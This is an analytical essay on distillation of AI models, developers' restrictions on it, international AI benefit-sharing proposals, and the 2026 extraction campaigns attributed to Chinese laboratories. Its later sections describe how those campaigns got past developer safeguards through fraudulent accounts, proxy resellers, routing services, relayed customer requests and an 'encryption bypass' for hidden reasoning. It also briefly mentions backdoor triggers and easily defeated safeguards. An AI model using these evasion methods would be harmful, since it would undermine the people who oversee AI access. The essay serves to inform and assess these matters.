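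Neither writer says how long "temporary" is. A delay may be enough to support the free-rider argument for restrictions, so the restrictions could be worth having even if both writers are entirely correct. Their case is stronger against people who expect a cut-off to keep China behind for good.

Xu also suggests that some distillation might suit the United States, because a student model can never be more capable than its teacher. He then qualifies this, noting that the people who build the models may learn to do better. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, has been less cautious, saying that the Chinese "can never get ahead of us" by distilling. Lambert offers a counterexample from Anthropic, whose mid-sized model, Claude Sonnet, was for a time ahead of the larger Opus. He attributes much of Sonnet's lead to distillation from Opus.

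### Customers who may not compete

The bans on competing use also apply to customers in America and Europe. They work much like a non-compete clause in a job contract, which stops an employee from taking what they have learned to a rival.

A firm that sells contract-checking software to lawyers might pay for Claude's answers for three years and have its own staff correct the mistakes. The corrected answers would be excellent training data for a cheaper model of its own, but they contain Claude's text, so the firm needs Anthropic's permission to train on them. Without that permission, each year as a customer adds more records that the firm cannot use to become independent of Anthropic.

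A non-compete clause can keep a person out of their trade, whereas a software firm under these restrictions may still build a model from other data. But switching suppliers helps less than it would in most markets, because OpenAI and Google both forbid customers to train rival models. A developer could answer that the ban keeps prices down for everybody else, because if it had to let customers copy its model, it would have to charge everyone more to cover the business it expected to lose.

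Developers have also enforced the rule lightly. Lambert recalls that academics and small open-model builders worried a lot about it in 2022 and 2023, but that the companies took no action against any of the smaller builders and the worry faded in 2024. This gives a start-up some comfort, but little if its investors ask what happens if the supplier changes its mind. Selective enforcement also lets a supplier wait and see which customers become serious competitors.

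Sokhansanj wants governments to leave commercial competition alone, and opposes measures that would give developers extra protection from lawful competitors. He does favour helping developers detect false accounts and prosecute people who evade a ban. He also wants the government to assure AI companies that they can share information about suspicious accounts without breaking antitrust law. That assurance would need firm limits, because companies that pool lists of suspected copiers could end up agreeing on which competitors to refuse.

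### Learning from Chinese models instead

A Western company can often lawfully learn from a stronger model if that model is Chinese. Thinking Machines, the American company that Mira Murati founded, released an open-weight model called Inkling in July 2026. The company says it began Inkling's fine-tuning with examples written by open-weight models, including Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) places this step in the final phase of training. It came at the start of that phase and used a small fraction of the computing, most of which went to reinforcement learning.

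Inkling now scores higher than Kimi K2.5 on some tests, including IFBench, which measures how well a model follows instructions (79.8 per cent to 70.2). Kimi does better on a set of very hard exam questions when both models can use tools. Inkling also has stronger safeguards, scoring 78.0 per cent to Kimi's 54.1 on a test that uses adversarial requests about weapons and violence. A developer that borrows from another model can evidently add protections the original lacked.

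Nvidia has gone further than Thinking Machines. Lambert describes its latest Nemotron models as in large part distilled from Chinese open-weight models. Using Claude or GPT in the same way without permission would have broken Anthropic's or OpenAI's terms.

The American developers can answer that Moonshot chose to let others use its model and they did not. A company doesn't have to give away its product because a competitor does. *To Distill, or Not to Distill?*, an essay from the venture capital firm Sequoia, accepts that permission is the difference but objects to the result. If Moonshot trained Kimi on Claude's answers, as Anthropic alleges, some of Claude's ability may have reached American companies through a Chinese model, even though they could not lawfully get it from Anthropic directly.

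Sequoia worries that Western companies are coming to depend on this route. It cites figures showing that Alibaba's Qwen models accounted for 1 per cent of new adaptations of open models in January 2024 and 69 per cent in February 2026. Companies can keep the versions they have downloaded, but Chinese officials have discussed limiting foreign access to later ones. Having the weights also isn't enough for a company to prove that a model hasn't been trained to misbehave when it meets a secret trigger. Nearly 200 American start-ups have nonetheless asked their government not to cut off Chinese open models, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), a report in China's state-run Global Times.

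If American developers' restrictions succeed in holding back the next Kimi model, they will therefore also leave American start-ups with a weaker model to distill from. That harm would be smaller if Millidge and Xu are right that Chinese progress depends little on distillation, but the restrictions would then achieve less too.

Sequoia proposes that the leading developers sell what it calls teacher access. Approved companies would pay to train on a model's answers under audit, perhaps only for certain abilities and some time after the model's release. Developers could exclude the most sensitive biological and cyber abilities. If they refused to sell access, the government could make it a condition of major federal AI contracts.

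Sequoia invests in start-ups, which would be the buyers. The price would be hard to settle because a developer would want to recover the sales it expected to lose to its own student models, and a small company might not be able to pay that much. The proposal also covers only Western and allied companies, so a health ministry elsewhere that wanted to train its own model would still have to turn to Chinese models.

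## The case for sharing through an international body

A health ministry that wants to train a leading model on its own records has little bargaining power. It is a small customer asking for unusually deep access, and the developer cannot easily check what it does with the results. An international body could negotiate for many ministries at once, pay for the work and vouch for how they used the model. Proposals for such a body differ on whether it should mainly buy access to companies' models or train its own.

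### What markets leave out

Ho and colleagues expect private developers, besides withholding deep access, to neglect some languages and local conditions and to charge more than poorer countries can pay. A joint purchaser might help. Suppose a model that takes clinical notes in a language spoken across ten countries would cost $20 million to develop, and each country's health ministry could pay $3 million. No ministry could afford it alone, but seven together could, so each of the ten has a reason to wait for the others to pay. A body that collected the money in advance could place the order.

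Gavi, the international vaccine alliance, does something similar for immunisation, and Ho and colleagues use it as one of their institutional models. It negotiates bulk contracts for low-income countries and uses advance market commitments, which are promises to buy a product that has not yet been developed.

The price problem may shrink without any help. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) reports that in January 2025 a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month everywhere. That was at least a fifth of average income in the countries the World Bank classes as low-income. Sending a million tokens to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and getting a million back cost about $18, or 17 per cent of monthly GDP per person in Ethiopia. But the paper adds that the price per token was falling rapidly. A ministry can also spread its bill over many patients.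 Cheaper tokens still would not give the ministry permission to retrain the model, or make the model good at a language its developer had ignored.

Some of the most useful models are not on general sale. Anthropic itself chose which organisations could use Claude Mythos Preview to find flaws in their software before attackers did. Ho and colleagues suggest that an international body could use advanced models for this kind of protective work, including repairs to critical infrastructure. Countries would then have some say in who received this early protection.

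### The Frontier AI Collaborative

Ho and colleagues propose a Frontier AI Collaborative, a partnership of governments and companies funded by member states and international development programmes. It would buy access from the leading developers, pay them to build what its members needed, or possibly develop models itself. Local businesses, charities and governments would help identify what people needed, and the Collaborative would also pay for training and infrastructure. When they wrote the paper, Ho and Barnhart worked at Google DeepMind and their co-author Miles Brundage worked at OpenAI, so the idea came partly from inside companies that would have to supply the models.

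They compare the Collaborative to Gavi and to the nuclear fuel bank of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Gavi exists to get vaccines to as many people as possible. The fuel bank is a reserve of uranium that a country can buy from if its usual supplier fails. Because uranium is dangerous, the bank guards it and releases it only under conditions. A body that handled advanced AI would have to make it widely available while keeping similar controls on its release.

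Ho and colleagues concede that this may not work. Models that can defend against dangerous AI are likely to be the ones most open to misuse, so the Collaborative would need strict limits on where its weights could go. It might also have to exclude states likely to use the technology for non-peaceful ends, or admit only states that have accepted safety rules.

Their other concession is more damaging to the case for sharing. Poor countries face obstacles much more basic than lack of access, and Ho and colleagues are unsure that the Collaborative would help them more than other development spending would. About a third of the world's population lacks reliable internet, according to Dennis and colleagues. A clinic without dependable electricity would gain more from a generator than from a clinical-notes model. The Collaborative's best early customers would probably be middle-income countries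 with working hospitals, digital records and some engineers, rather than the countries most in need.

### An allied project that trains its own model

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a much larger project, in which the United States and its allies would pool money with companies such as Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic to build an enormous computing cluster and train a leading model on it. The allies would include Britain, Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and some EU countries. He writes that if past trends continue, a single training run will cost between $10 billion and $100 billion within a decade, which only the richest companies and states could afford.

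His closest comparison is the programme that built the F-35 fighter. Allies joined at one of three tiers based on what they paid, and their tier affected how much technology they received and how soon they got access. The American government would probably make the final decisions in the AI project too, after consulting the others. Belfield ranks the project against a purely private one and a purely national one on seven properties. He puts it first on five, including safety and legitimacy, second to a national project on security, and last on feasibility. These rankings are his own judgements, and he offers them as a contribution to an unsettled debate.

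Belfield describes two ways members could use the finished model. In the first, the project keeps the weights, and users in every member country send requests to a central API. In the second, the project securely transfers the weights to a licensed company or public agency in each country, which can fine-tune the model for local purposes and run its own API. He compares this to a central plant that enriches uranium and ships it to power stations under IAEA monitoring. Inspectors from a similar agency for AI would check that no operator copied the model or trained it to do something dangerous.

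The choice affects what an outsider could steal. Through the central API, a dishonest user can collect only text, and the project can see every request. A local operator could give a health ministry quicker responses and a version trained on its own records, but each operator is another place from which the weights could leak. Suppose there are twelve operators and each has a 2 per cent chance of losing its copy in a given year. If those chances are independent, the chance of at least one leak is

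$$1 - 0.98^{12} \approx 0.22$$

or more than one in five. The 2 per cent is invented, but Belfield himself reports that no AI company in 2024 met the security level at which it could probably stop criminal gangs or disloyal insiders. Twelve operators would all have to do better than the companies did then.

Either route serves only member countries, and most of the countries that markets neglect would not be members. Belfield addresses this in a footnote, noting the moral argument that everyone shares the risks of AI and so should share the benefits, but he says many international agreements look more like deals. Under the Convention on Biological Diversity, for example, poorer countries offer genetic resources and get a share of the benefits. They might similarly bargain with the data that developers use for training. He leaves open how much bargaining power this would give them.

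### Access in exchange for safety rules

Both proposals would also use access to persuade countries to accept rules. Ho and colleagues suggest offering the Collaborative's technology to states that agree to regulate AI more strictly or to restrict its military use. Dennis and colleagues compare such bargains to Atoms for Peace, the 1950s American programme that offered help with civilian nuclear power while trying to limit the spread of weapons. Belfield would rely more on chips. Under his proposed Secure Chips Agreement, only countries with certified AI regulation could import the most advanced chips.

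How well sharing through an international body works depends on what a country could get without joining. A government that can already buy Claude through the ordinary API, or download a Chinese model, will accept new rules only in return for something better. The newest models, deep access and large numbers of chips might be enough.

The offer also appeals most to states with no advanced AI industry. They give up little by accepting safety rules and gain a lot from access, but they were not about to build a dangerous model anyway. China and the United States have the laboratories whose conduct matters most, and they need the access least. Rules in smaller countries would still have some value, because a developer could otherwise move its data centres to wherever regulation was weakest. Belfield's chip agreement aims partly to prevent this.

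Dennis and colleagues also consider whether sharing could ease a race between states. A country that expects a share of the benefits loses less by coming second, so it has less reason to cut corners on safety. But they cite models of competition in which sharing the technology itself intensifies the race, because it brings the lagging state close enough to think it can win. This is a reason to share finished services rather than weights and training methods, and developers would also prefer that.

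Governments must agree on the rules before any international body can offer access in exchange for compliance. Governments and companies still disagree about the risks, the safeguards and who should set them (Center on International Cooperation, *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance*, 2026).

### What exists so far

Governments have been much quicker to create forums for discussing access than ways to provide it. The United Nations held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026. Secretary-General António Guterres called there for wider access to AI for the billions of people who lack it (allAfrica, 2026).

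Ten days later, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). The founding members include China, Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan. Xi Jinping presented it as an answer to "the call of the Global South", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). The agreement commits members to AI that is beneficial, safe and fair, but Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) gives no budget and mentions no model that members will be able to use. China's laboratories already give away strong models, so WAICO could distribute those without resolving access to proprietary ones.

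At the UN General Assembly in September, 128 of 194 speeches mentioned AI, up from only five speeches four years earlier (Center on International Cooperation, *From the General Assembly to the Security Council*, 2026). South Korea's president proposed a Global AI Hub so that no country would miss the basic benefits. Pakistan supported calls to slow the development of the most advanced models but warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping" (Jahangir and Hendrix, *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN*, 2026). At the Security Council that week, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that international dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". While his government holds that view, a universal body with authority over American models is very unlikely. A purchasing body that signed contracts with willing companies would need less cooperation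 from Washington, though export rules could still stop it.

| Body or scheme | Status | Money | Access to leading models |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | First met in July 2026 | A forum, not a fund | Discusses access only |
| WAICO | 29 countries signed its founding agreement in July 2026 | No budget in the launch announcements | None announced |
| Export-Import Bank of the United States | Operating | Nearly $8 million for AI purchases, 2020 to 2023 | Finances purchases from American companies |
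| US Partnership for Global Inclusivity on AI | Announced in 2024 | $100 million pledged | Aims to widen it |
| South Korea's Global AI Hub | Proposed in September 2026 | None announced | None yet |
| Frontier AI Collaborative | Proposed in 2023 | None | None |
| Belfield's allied partnership | Proposed in 2024 | None | None |

The funded schemes are national, and their budgets are small. Dennis and colleagues reviewed the field in early 2025 and found no initiative large or inclusive enough to count as a comprehensive global scheme. WAICO has the membership for such a scheme, but it has not yet shown that it has anything to distribute.

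### Other ways to spread the benefits

A new body would have to improve on existing arrangements. *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) distinguishes benefits that spread passively through markets from benefits that someone deliberately shares. By January 2025 people in most countries could use ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini through the market, and Dennis and colleagues accept that deliberate sharing might be redundant. It probably is redundant for a teacher who wants help with lesson plans. But buying access does less for a government that wants to retrain a model or build on its answers, because the developer's technical limits and contract terms still apply.

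Companies could also charge less in poorer countries, as Netflix and Microsoft do. No leading AI developer had done so as of January 2025. Customers elsewhere could disguise their location to get the lower price, and some developers were already losing money.

National export programmes can act quickly because one government decides. The Export-Import Bank lends foreign buyers money for American AI, and China promises poorer countries infrastructure and AI products under its Global AI Governance Initiative. Each government wants recipients to keep buying from its companies and to support it diplomatically. Dennis and colleagues warn that a supplier might require a recipient to use only the supplier's cloud services, or forbid it to develop competing models. A country with offers from both Washington and Beijing could use each offer to negotiate better terms from the other, which it could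 not do with a single global body.

A ministry that downloads an open-weight model avoids both conditions and queues. Nobody can withdraw its copy, and it can train the model on patient records without sending them abroad. But *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026), from the United Nations University, points out that an openly licensed system may remain out of reach for people who lack the computing power, data and expertise to run it. The report also notes that no AI system has yet met the formal standard for a digital public good. An international body could pay for computers and engineers to run models that are already free, without needing any developer's permission. This is the cheapest way for such a body to share AI, and it threatens no company's secrets, but users would have to do without the abilities that only proprietary models have.

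Governments can also build models themselves. The Economic Security Project's *The Global Rise of Public AI* (2025) describes states investing in cloud computing, large datasets and models to pursue national goals. A public laboratory can prioritize a neglected language and set its own terms of use. Few governments could afford to build a model as capable as those of the leading companies, so most would do better to adapt an open one, as India's government has planned to do.

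AI companies could also share money instead of models. *The Windfall Clause* (2019) proposes that they promise in advance to give away a rising share of any enormous profits. The rates would depend on how large the profits were relative to the world economy. For example, if the world produced $100 trillion a year, a company might pledge 1 per cent of profits between $100 billion and $1 trillion and 20 per cent of anything above that. It would give nothing on a profit of $50 billion, and $209 billion on a profit of $2 trillion. Recipients could spend the money on clinics, generators or AI, and nobody would get a chance to copy a model. But a company would owe nothing until its profits passed the threshold, which could be set very high, and a developer under pressure from investors might abandon its promise unless it was legally binding.

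### Would sharing spread dangerous abilities?

A model that helps a health ministry study a disease might also help someone make a disease more harmful. Dennis and colleagues warn that the harm of sharing could outweigh the benefits, and that poorer countries might suffer most because they have fewer means to respond. They suggest starting with narrow applications for health, farming and public services, and offering general models only through interfaces that limit what users can do.

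The danger of sharing a model also depends on what people can already get. Anyone can download GLM-5.3, whose safeguards Anthropic's researchers often defeated with simple techniques. A hosted model of similar ability, with working safeguards and known users, would add little to that risk, but a much stronger model could add a great deal. The models that would most persuade a country to accept safety rules are therefore also the most dangerous to share. If the body supplies only what is already freely available, it can do so fairly safely, but countries will have little reason to accept the rules in return.

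### Access that someone can take away

A hospital system built around a hosted model stops working if the supplier withdraws the model. Dennis and colleagues warn that a recipient could end up more vulnerable than if nobody had shared anything, and that a powerful state might threaten to cut off access to win concessions on other issues. They recommend mechanisms that hold suppliers to their commitments but do not describe them in detail.

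The worry about being cut off is reasonable, since Anthropic and OpenAI have both cut off large American customers. But a ministry that buys directly from a company faces the same risk with less protection. An international body with contracts from several suppliers could move the ministry to another model, much as the nuclear fuel bank protects a power station against losing its supplier. Belfield's licensed operators would offer firmer protection because the model weights would already be in the country, although the recipient would still depend on the project for new versions.

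If access is to reward good conduct, somebody must be able to end it for bad conduct, so no arrangement can entirely remove the risk of losing it. An international body can at least require evidence and a hearing before access is ended, and forbid suppliers from cutting off hospitals over a trade dispute. It is doubtful whether the United States would accept such limits on its own companies.

### Why a developer would join

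Companies already say they want to spread the benefits of AI. OpenAI's charter lists "broadly distributed benefits" as its first principle, and Google DeepMind promises in its mission statement that AI will benefit everyone. Such statements are easy to make. A better reason to expect cooperation is that developers want customers in growing markets, and the American and Chinese governments each want those customers to choose their own country's technology over the other's. A body that brought many countries together under one contract would save a developer from having to find and check each country itself.

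The gain may still be too small to justify the risk of copying. Suppose the clinical-notes project brings in $30 million from ten ministries and costs $20 million, so the developer makes $10 million. If a rival copied the model through one of those ministries, the developer would lose a year's lead worth, say, $2 billion. The contract is then worth signing only if it raises the chance of copying by less than half a percentage point. Fear of copying could therefore stop a useful project even if nearly every ministry were honest.

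Governments could try to compel developers instead. Belfield expects companies to join his partnership partly because it would get the best chips first, and perhaps exclusively. That might persuade a company that could not otherwise train its next model, but it requires the American government to favour the project over the country's own most successful firms. A purchasing body has no such power. It could pay more, but each extra million dollars would cover only 0.05 percentage points of added copying risk. If safeguards instead reduced the added risk to 0.1 percentage points, the expected loss would be $2 million, and the developer could still expect to profit from the original contract.

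## What the recorded extraction campaigns show

A developer deciding whether to serve ten health ministries would want to know how likely one of them is to copy the model, but nobody has published such an estimate. The public evidence is a series of accusations, most from 2026, in which developers and the US government say outsiders collected a model's answers to train a competitor. These accusations leave little doubt that this happens on a large scale, but they are a poor guide to how openly identified customers behave, because most of the accused had hidden who they were.

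### The accusations

On 12 February, Google and OpenAI each accused others of trying to extract their models' capabilities. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), one campaign sent Gemini more than 100,000 prompts, apparently to reproduce its reasoning ability in languages other than English. Google says it caught the campaign in real time. It blamed extraction attempts on companies and researchers around the world, without naming them. In a memo to US lawmakers, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American models, as The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026) reported. OpenAI also mentioned other Chinese model providers and university laboratories in the memo.

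On 23 February Anthropic reported that three companies had made over 16 million exchanges (an exchange is one request and its answer) through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax was responsible for more than 13 million of the exchanges, and DeepSeek, by far the best known of the three, for about 1 per cent.

In a memo on 23 April, the White House blamed the campaigns mainly on actors based in China, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). By September, Anthropic had accused seven Chinese laboratories and reported far higher counts.

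On 30 September, OpenAI disclosed a campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, reports that OpenAI first saw low-level activity on 1 July and had found 15,000 suspicious users by the time it stopped the operation on 28 July. OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" to people associated with Moonshot, but said it was unclear whether all the activity was related.

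| Accuser | Accused | Period | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Threat Intelligence Group, February 2026 | Nobody named | Not stated | Over 100,000 prompts |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | MiniMax | Not stated | Over 13 million exchanges |
| | Moonshot | Not stated | Over 3.4 million |
| | DeepSeek | Not stated | Over 150,000 |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | Alibaba | May to July 2026 | Over 151 million exchanges |
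| | Moonshot | May to July 2026 | Over 23 million |
| | DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | Over 12.1 million |
| | Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July 2026 | Over 3.4 million |
| | Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April 2026 | Over 400,000 |
| | SenseTime and MiniMax | Not stated | None given |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | People associated with Moonshot, for part of the activity | 24 and 25 July 2026 | 16,000 requests from over 4,000 users |

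### What the counts measure

Anthropic's September figures add up to about 190 million exchanges, nearly twelve times the February total. Comparing the companies' totals is misleading because they cover very different periods. DeepSeek's total is a twelfth of Alibaba's, but it covers only two weeks. DeepSeek averaged about 860,000 exchanges per day and Alibaba about 1.6 million. Moonshot averaged roughly 250,000, Zhipu 200,000 and Xiaomi 20,000.

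An exchange is also not the same as a training example. Anthropic says most of Zhipu's exchanges over one ten-day period went to cleaning material it had already extracted. Some of Moonshot's were questions from its own customers. OpenAI counted only requests that fitted one extraction pattern, whereas Anthropic counted everything it attributed to a laboratory's campaign. The table therefore doesn't show that Moonshot took a thousand times more from Claude than from GPT. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Disrupts Reasoning Extraction Campaign Linked to Moonshot AI Associates* (2026) adds that the 16,000 requests OpenAI counted were attempts, some of which may have failed.

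Nathan Lambert has estimated that the 16 million exchanges Anthropic disclosed in February contained between 150 billion and 400 billion tokens, according to CNAS. The top of that range is nearly three times the bottom, so the number of exchanges is only a rough measure of the amount of text, and neither figure measures how useful the text was to the laboratories.

The growth between February and September probably reflects both more copying and better detection. CNAS points out that published figures cover only the campaigns that developers detected and chose to disclose. The developers have not published their total traffic, so outsiders cannot tell whether 190 million exchanges are a large share of Claude's use or a very small one.

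The figures also probably overstate China's share of unauthorised distillation. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so a Chinese laboratory has to use false accounts or an intermediary, and both attract investigators. An American start-up can train on Claude's answers from an account in its own name. Musk made his admission about xAI under questioning in court, and no developer's list of campaigns had included xAI.

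Counts of closed accounts are harder still to interpret. 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, reports that OpenAI had been closing thousands of coordinated accounts a week, and in some weeks tens of thousands. OpenAI closes whole networks at once, so one copier may account for many closures. Some people also lose accounts and can't find out why. 机器之心's *突发：OpenAI开始大规模封号* (2026) reports that many of those banned in a wave on 8 November had resold or shared their access, but others said they had done neither. OpenAI had not explained the bans at the time, and the link to distillation was speculation.

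Anthropic saw no extraction attempts on Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which it does not offer to the general public. This is to be expected if selective release works, since a laboratory that relies on thousands of throwaway accounts can't get them for a model that only approved organisations may use. It doesn't show that the approved organisations are honest, because Anthropic would see nothing unusual if one of them saved the answers to its normal questions.

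### The intermediaries

Most of the accused laboratories reached the models through intermediaries. CNAS sorts the information an investigator might use to catch them into four kinds: what the prompts ask for, who the customer is, where on the internet the request starts, and how the customer behaves over time. A developer that sells directly sees nearly all of this information, but loses some of it with each intermediary.

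Cloud hosts such as Amazon Web Services run other companies' models on their own computers. When someone uses Claude through Amazon's service, the request goes to Amazon, which promises not to share customers' inputs or the model's outputs with the model's developer. That promise protects customers such as hospitals, but it also makes copying harder for the developer to detect. Cloud hosts have less reason than developers to look for copiers, because they also sell models from DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot, and their business doesn't depend on any one model staying ahead.

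Routing services such as OpenRouter give programmers one connection to many companies' models and send each request wherever the price or quality is best. The service may present its own credentials to the company hosting the model, so the host sees OpenRouter instead of the person behind the request. It also spreads a customer's requests over several hosts, so no host sees the whole pattern. OpenRouter offers a setting that limits requests to models whose owners permit distillation, but the customer decides whether to turn it on. Programmers can also run free routing software themselves, which leaves no outside routing company to ask about the requests.

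Proxy resellers, also called transfer stations, hide their customers' identities from developers. They sell access to people in places the developers don't serve, and most of the requests they pass on are for ordinary work such as coding and translation. Anthropic found one network running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, which mixed copying with unrelated requests. Just Security writes that when Anthropic closed accounts, replacements appeared within hours. The trade is quite open. CNAS found a Claude reseller with over 50,000 transactions on a Chinese shopping site. Another reseller, CloseAI, claims Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent as clients and lists the cost of bans among its operating expenses.

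| Party | Prompts | Customer's identity | Network origin | Pattern of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer selling directly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, on its own service |
| Cloud host | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, on its own service |
| Developer whose model a cloud host runs | Little or nothing | Little or nothing | Little or nothing | Little or nothing |
| Routing service | Yes, as they pass through | Yes | Yes | Only what passes through it |
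| Reseller that forwards requests | Yes | Often | Often | Only what passes through it |
| Developer receiving a reseller's requests | Yes | A false one | The reseller's | Many customers mixed together |

CNAS noticed that the three laboratories Anthropic accused in February had used similar methods, and suggested that they might have coordinated. A shared supplier would explain the similarity just as well. Anthropic later found that some of the accounts Alibaba was using also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, which supports the simpler explanation of a shared supplier. Shared accounts also make attribution harder, because Anthropic can't tell from the account alone which laboratory sent a given request.

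A body that bought access for many governments would also be an intermediary. If it sent every ministry's requests through one account, the developer would see a single customer making many varied requests, much as it does with a routing service. The body could avoid this by telling the developer which ministry sent each request.

### Relayed requests and stored transcripts

According to Anthropic's September disclosures, Moonshot secretly passed some of its customers' requests to Claude and showed them Claude's answers as though they had come from Kimi. This practice harms people who never meant to copy anything. In one ten-day period, Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests using 5,380 fraudulent accounts that mostly appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. It kept at least some of the exchanges and built a system for turning them into training data.

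If Anthropic is right, Moonshot had two reasons to relay its customers' questions. The customers got answers from a stronger model than the one they were paying for, and Moonshot got real questions paired with those answers. Relayed questions are also hard to recognise as copying, since each comes from a person with a real task. But there were only 30,000 a day, about an eighth of Moonshot's average daily traffic. Unless Moonshot relayed far more at other times, most of its exchanges had some other purpose.

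According to Anthropic, DeepSeek picked out customers who were using its models through certain coding tools and relayed some of their requests to Claude Opus. Xiaomi answered customers with its own MiMo models, saved the conversations and later replayed them through Claude to produce better training material. Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi offered a free trial of one model partly to attract conversations worth replaying, because most of the traffic arrived just as the trial was ending. The timing is suggestive, but free trials are common, and Xiaomi might have decided to use the conversations only after collecting them.

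The requests contained information that the people who wrote them would not have sent to an American company. One customer, whom Anthropic thinks was probably affiliated with the Chinese military, asked Kimi to analyse footage of a single person from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu. Requests that DeepSeek relayed contained working passwords for a Russian government database. Xiaomi's replayed conversations included names, contact details and company data from hundreds of users in at least a dozen languages. Anthropic does not know whether Moonshot told its customers that it was passing on their requests, and thinks DeepSeek probably did not tell its own.

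A health ministry that chose a hosted Chinese model to keep its records away from American companies could therefore have sent those records to one of those companies anyway. It could have avoided this by downloading the weights and running the model itself.

Other laboratories got transcripts without sending the requests themselves. SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors, which had got them from applications and routing services that logged the conversations they handled. Anthropic says MiniMax set up a reseller through a shell company that does not disclose the connection. The reseller offers only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, not MiniMax's own. Anthropic infers that its purpose is to collect conversations for training. That is a reasonable guess, though the purpose could also be to make money from reselling access.

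This secondary market is the largest known gap in the counts. A laboratory that buys a million stored exchanges sends the developer no requests, and the developer's logs show only ordinary use by the original customers. Anthropic gave no figure for SenseTime and probably couldn't have. The company can close a reseller's accounts, but it can't recover transcripts already sold.

### The joint advisory

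On 8 September the NSA, CISA and the FBI published what SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) called the US government's most detailed public account of the campaigns. The agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. Their list adds StepFun to Anthropic's seven and omits Xiaomi and SenseTime. They put the total at billions of tokens over millions of exchanges, which is vague enough to fit almost any of the companies' own counts. They also said laboratories got cheap access another way, by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among teams of developers.

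The section on DeepSeek contains a plain error. NSA, CISA and FBI officials write that DeepSeek distilled twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, and they date R1's release to early 2025. But at least eight of the twelve came out after R1, so the original R1 cannot have been trained on their outputs. Claude 3.7 appeared in February 2025, the Gemini 2.5 previews in the spring, Claude Sonnet 4 in May, Grok 4 in July, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 in August, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September.

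DeepSeek released a new R1 in May 2025 and several versions of V3 during the year, keeping the same names, and the agencies may have meant those updates. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out well after mid-2025, so either the list or the period is wrong.

The mistake also weakens the agencies' objection that DeepSeek's $5.6 million training figure leaves out distilled data. That figure is for the original V3, which DeepSeek released in December 2024. Of the models on the list, only members of the GPT-4 family existed by then. DeepSeek may well have used them, but the other models came out too late to have supplied data for V3.

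The agencies count gpt-oss-20b among the models Moonshot distilled, although OpenAI gives that model's weights away under a licence that does not forbid training on its outputs. They also write that Moonshot extracted "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. In its own account of the campaign, Anthropic says that the great majority of the relayed requests went to Opus, and it doesn't mention Fable. The agencies may know of traffic that Anthropic could not see, for example through a cloud host, but they have published no evidence of it.

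These errors suggest that somebody merged lists from different periods without checking them against release dates. They give no reason to doubt that the campaigns took place, since the companies had reported several of them separately. But the advisory is not reliable enough to establish which American model contributed to which Chinese one.

### What outsiders can check

To prove a charge of unauthorised distillation, a developer has to show that the requests happened, that a particular company sent them, and that the company trained a model on the answers. The developer's logs are good evidence that the requests happened.

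Anthropic said in February that it had identified the senders from internet addresses, the technical data attached to requests and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies that had seen the same activity. It says it traced DeepSeek's accounts to individual researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. Such evidence would be persuasive if people could examine it, but Anthropic has published none of it. OpenAI gave no technical grounds for naming Moonshot and told Johnson that it was withholding further information "for security reasons".

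Secrecy has a real justification, because a copier who knows how it was detected can avoid detection next time. But Anthropic weighs that risk differently for a fraudulent network of dating apps in the same September report, where it lists web domains and a network address the operation used so that others can look for them. It lists no domains or addresses for the seven laboratories, and it does not name MiniMax's alleged shell company, which a journalist could look up in a company register if the name were public.

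Training is the hardest part to observe because it happens on the laboratory's own computers. But Anthropic says SenseTime used Claude to write its distillation software and to launch and monitor training runs, so some of that work would have passed through Anthropic's systems. Anthropic also says that Claude's reasoning helped train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, but doesn't say how it knows. Its evidence about MiniMax is ambiguous. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. A copier would do that, but so would many programmers who just wanted the best model available.

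The cases against DeepSeek and Moonshot have the most support, because Anthropic and OpenAI have each accused both. The two American companies share information about copying, so their conclusions are not fully independent, and the government may have relied on those conclusions. But the two companies' logs record different traffic, and the charge against either laboratory could be wholly false only if Anthropic and OpenAI had both misidentified the same company.

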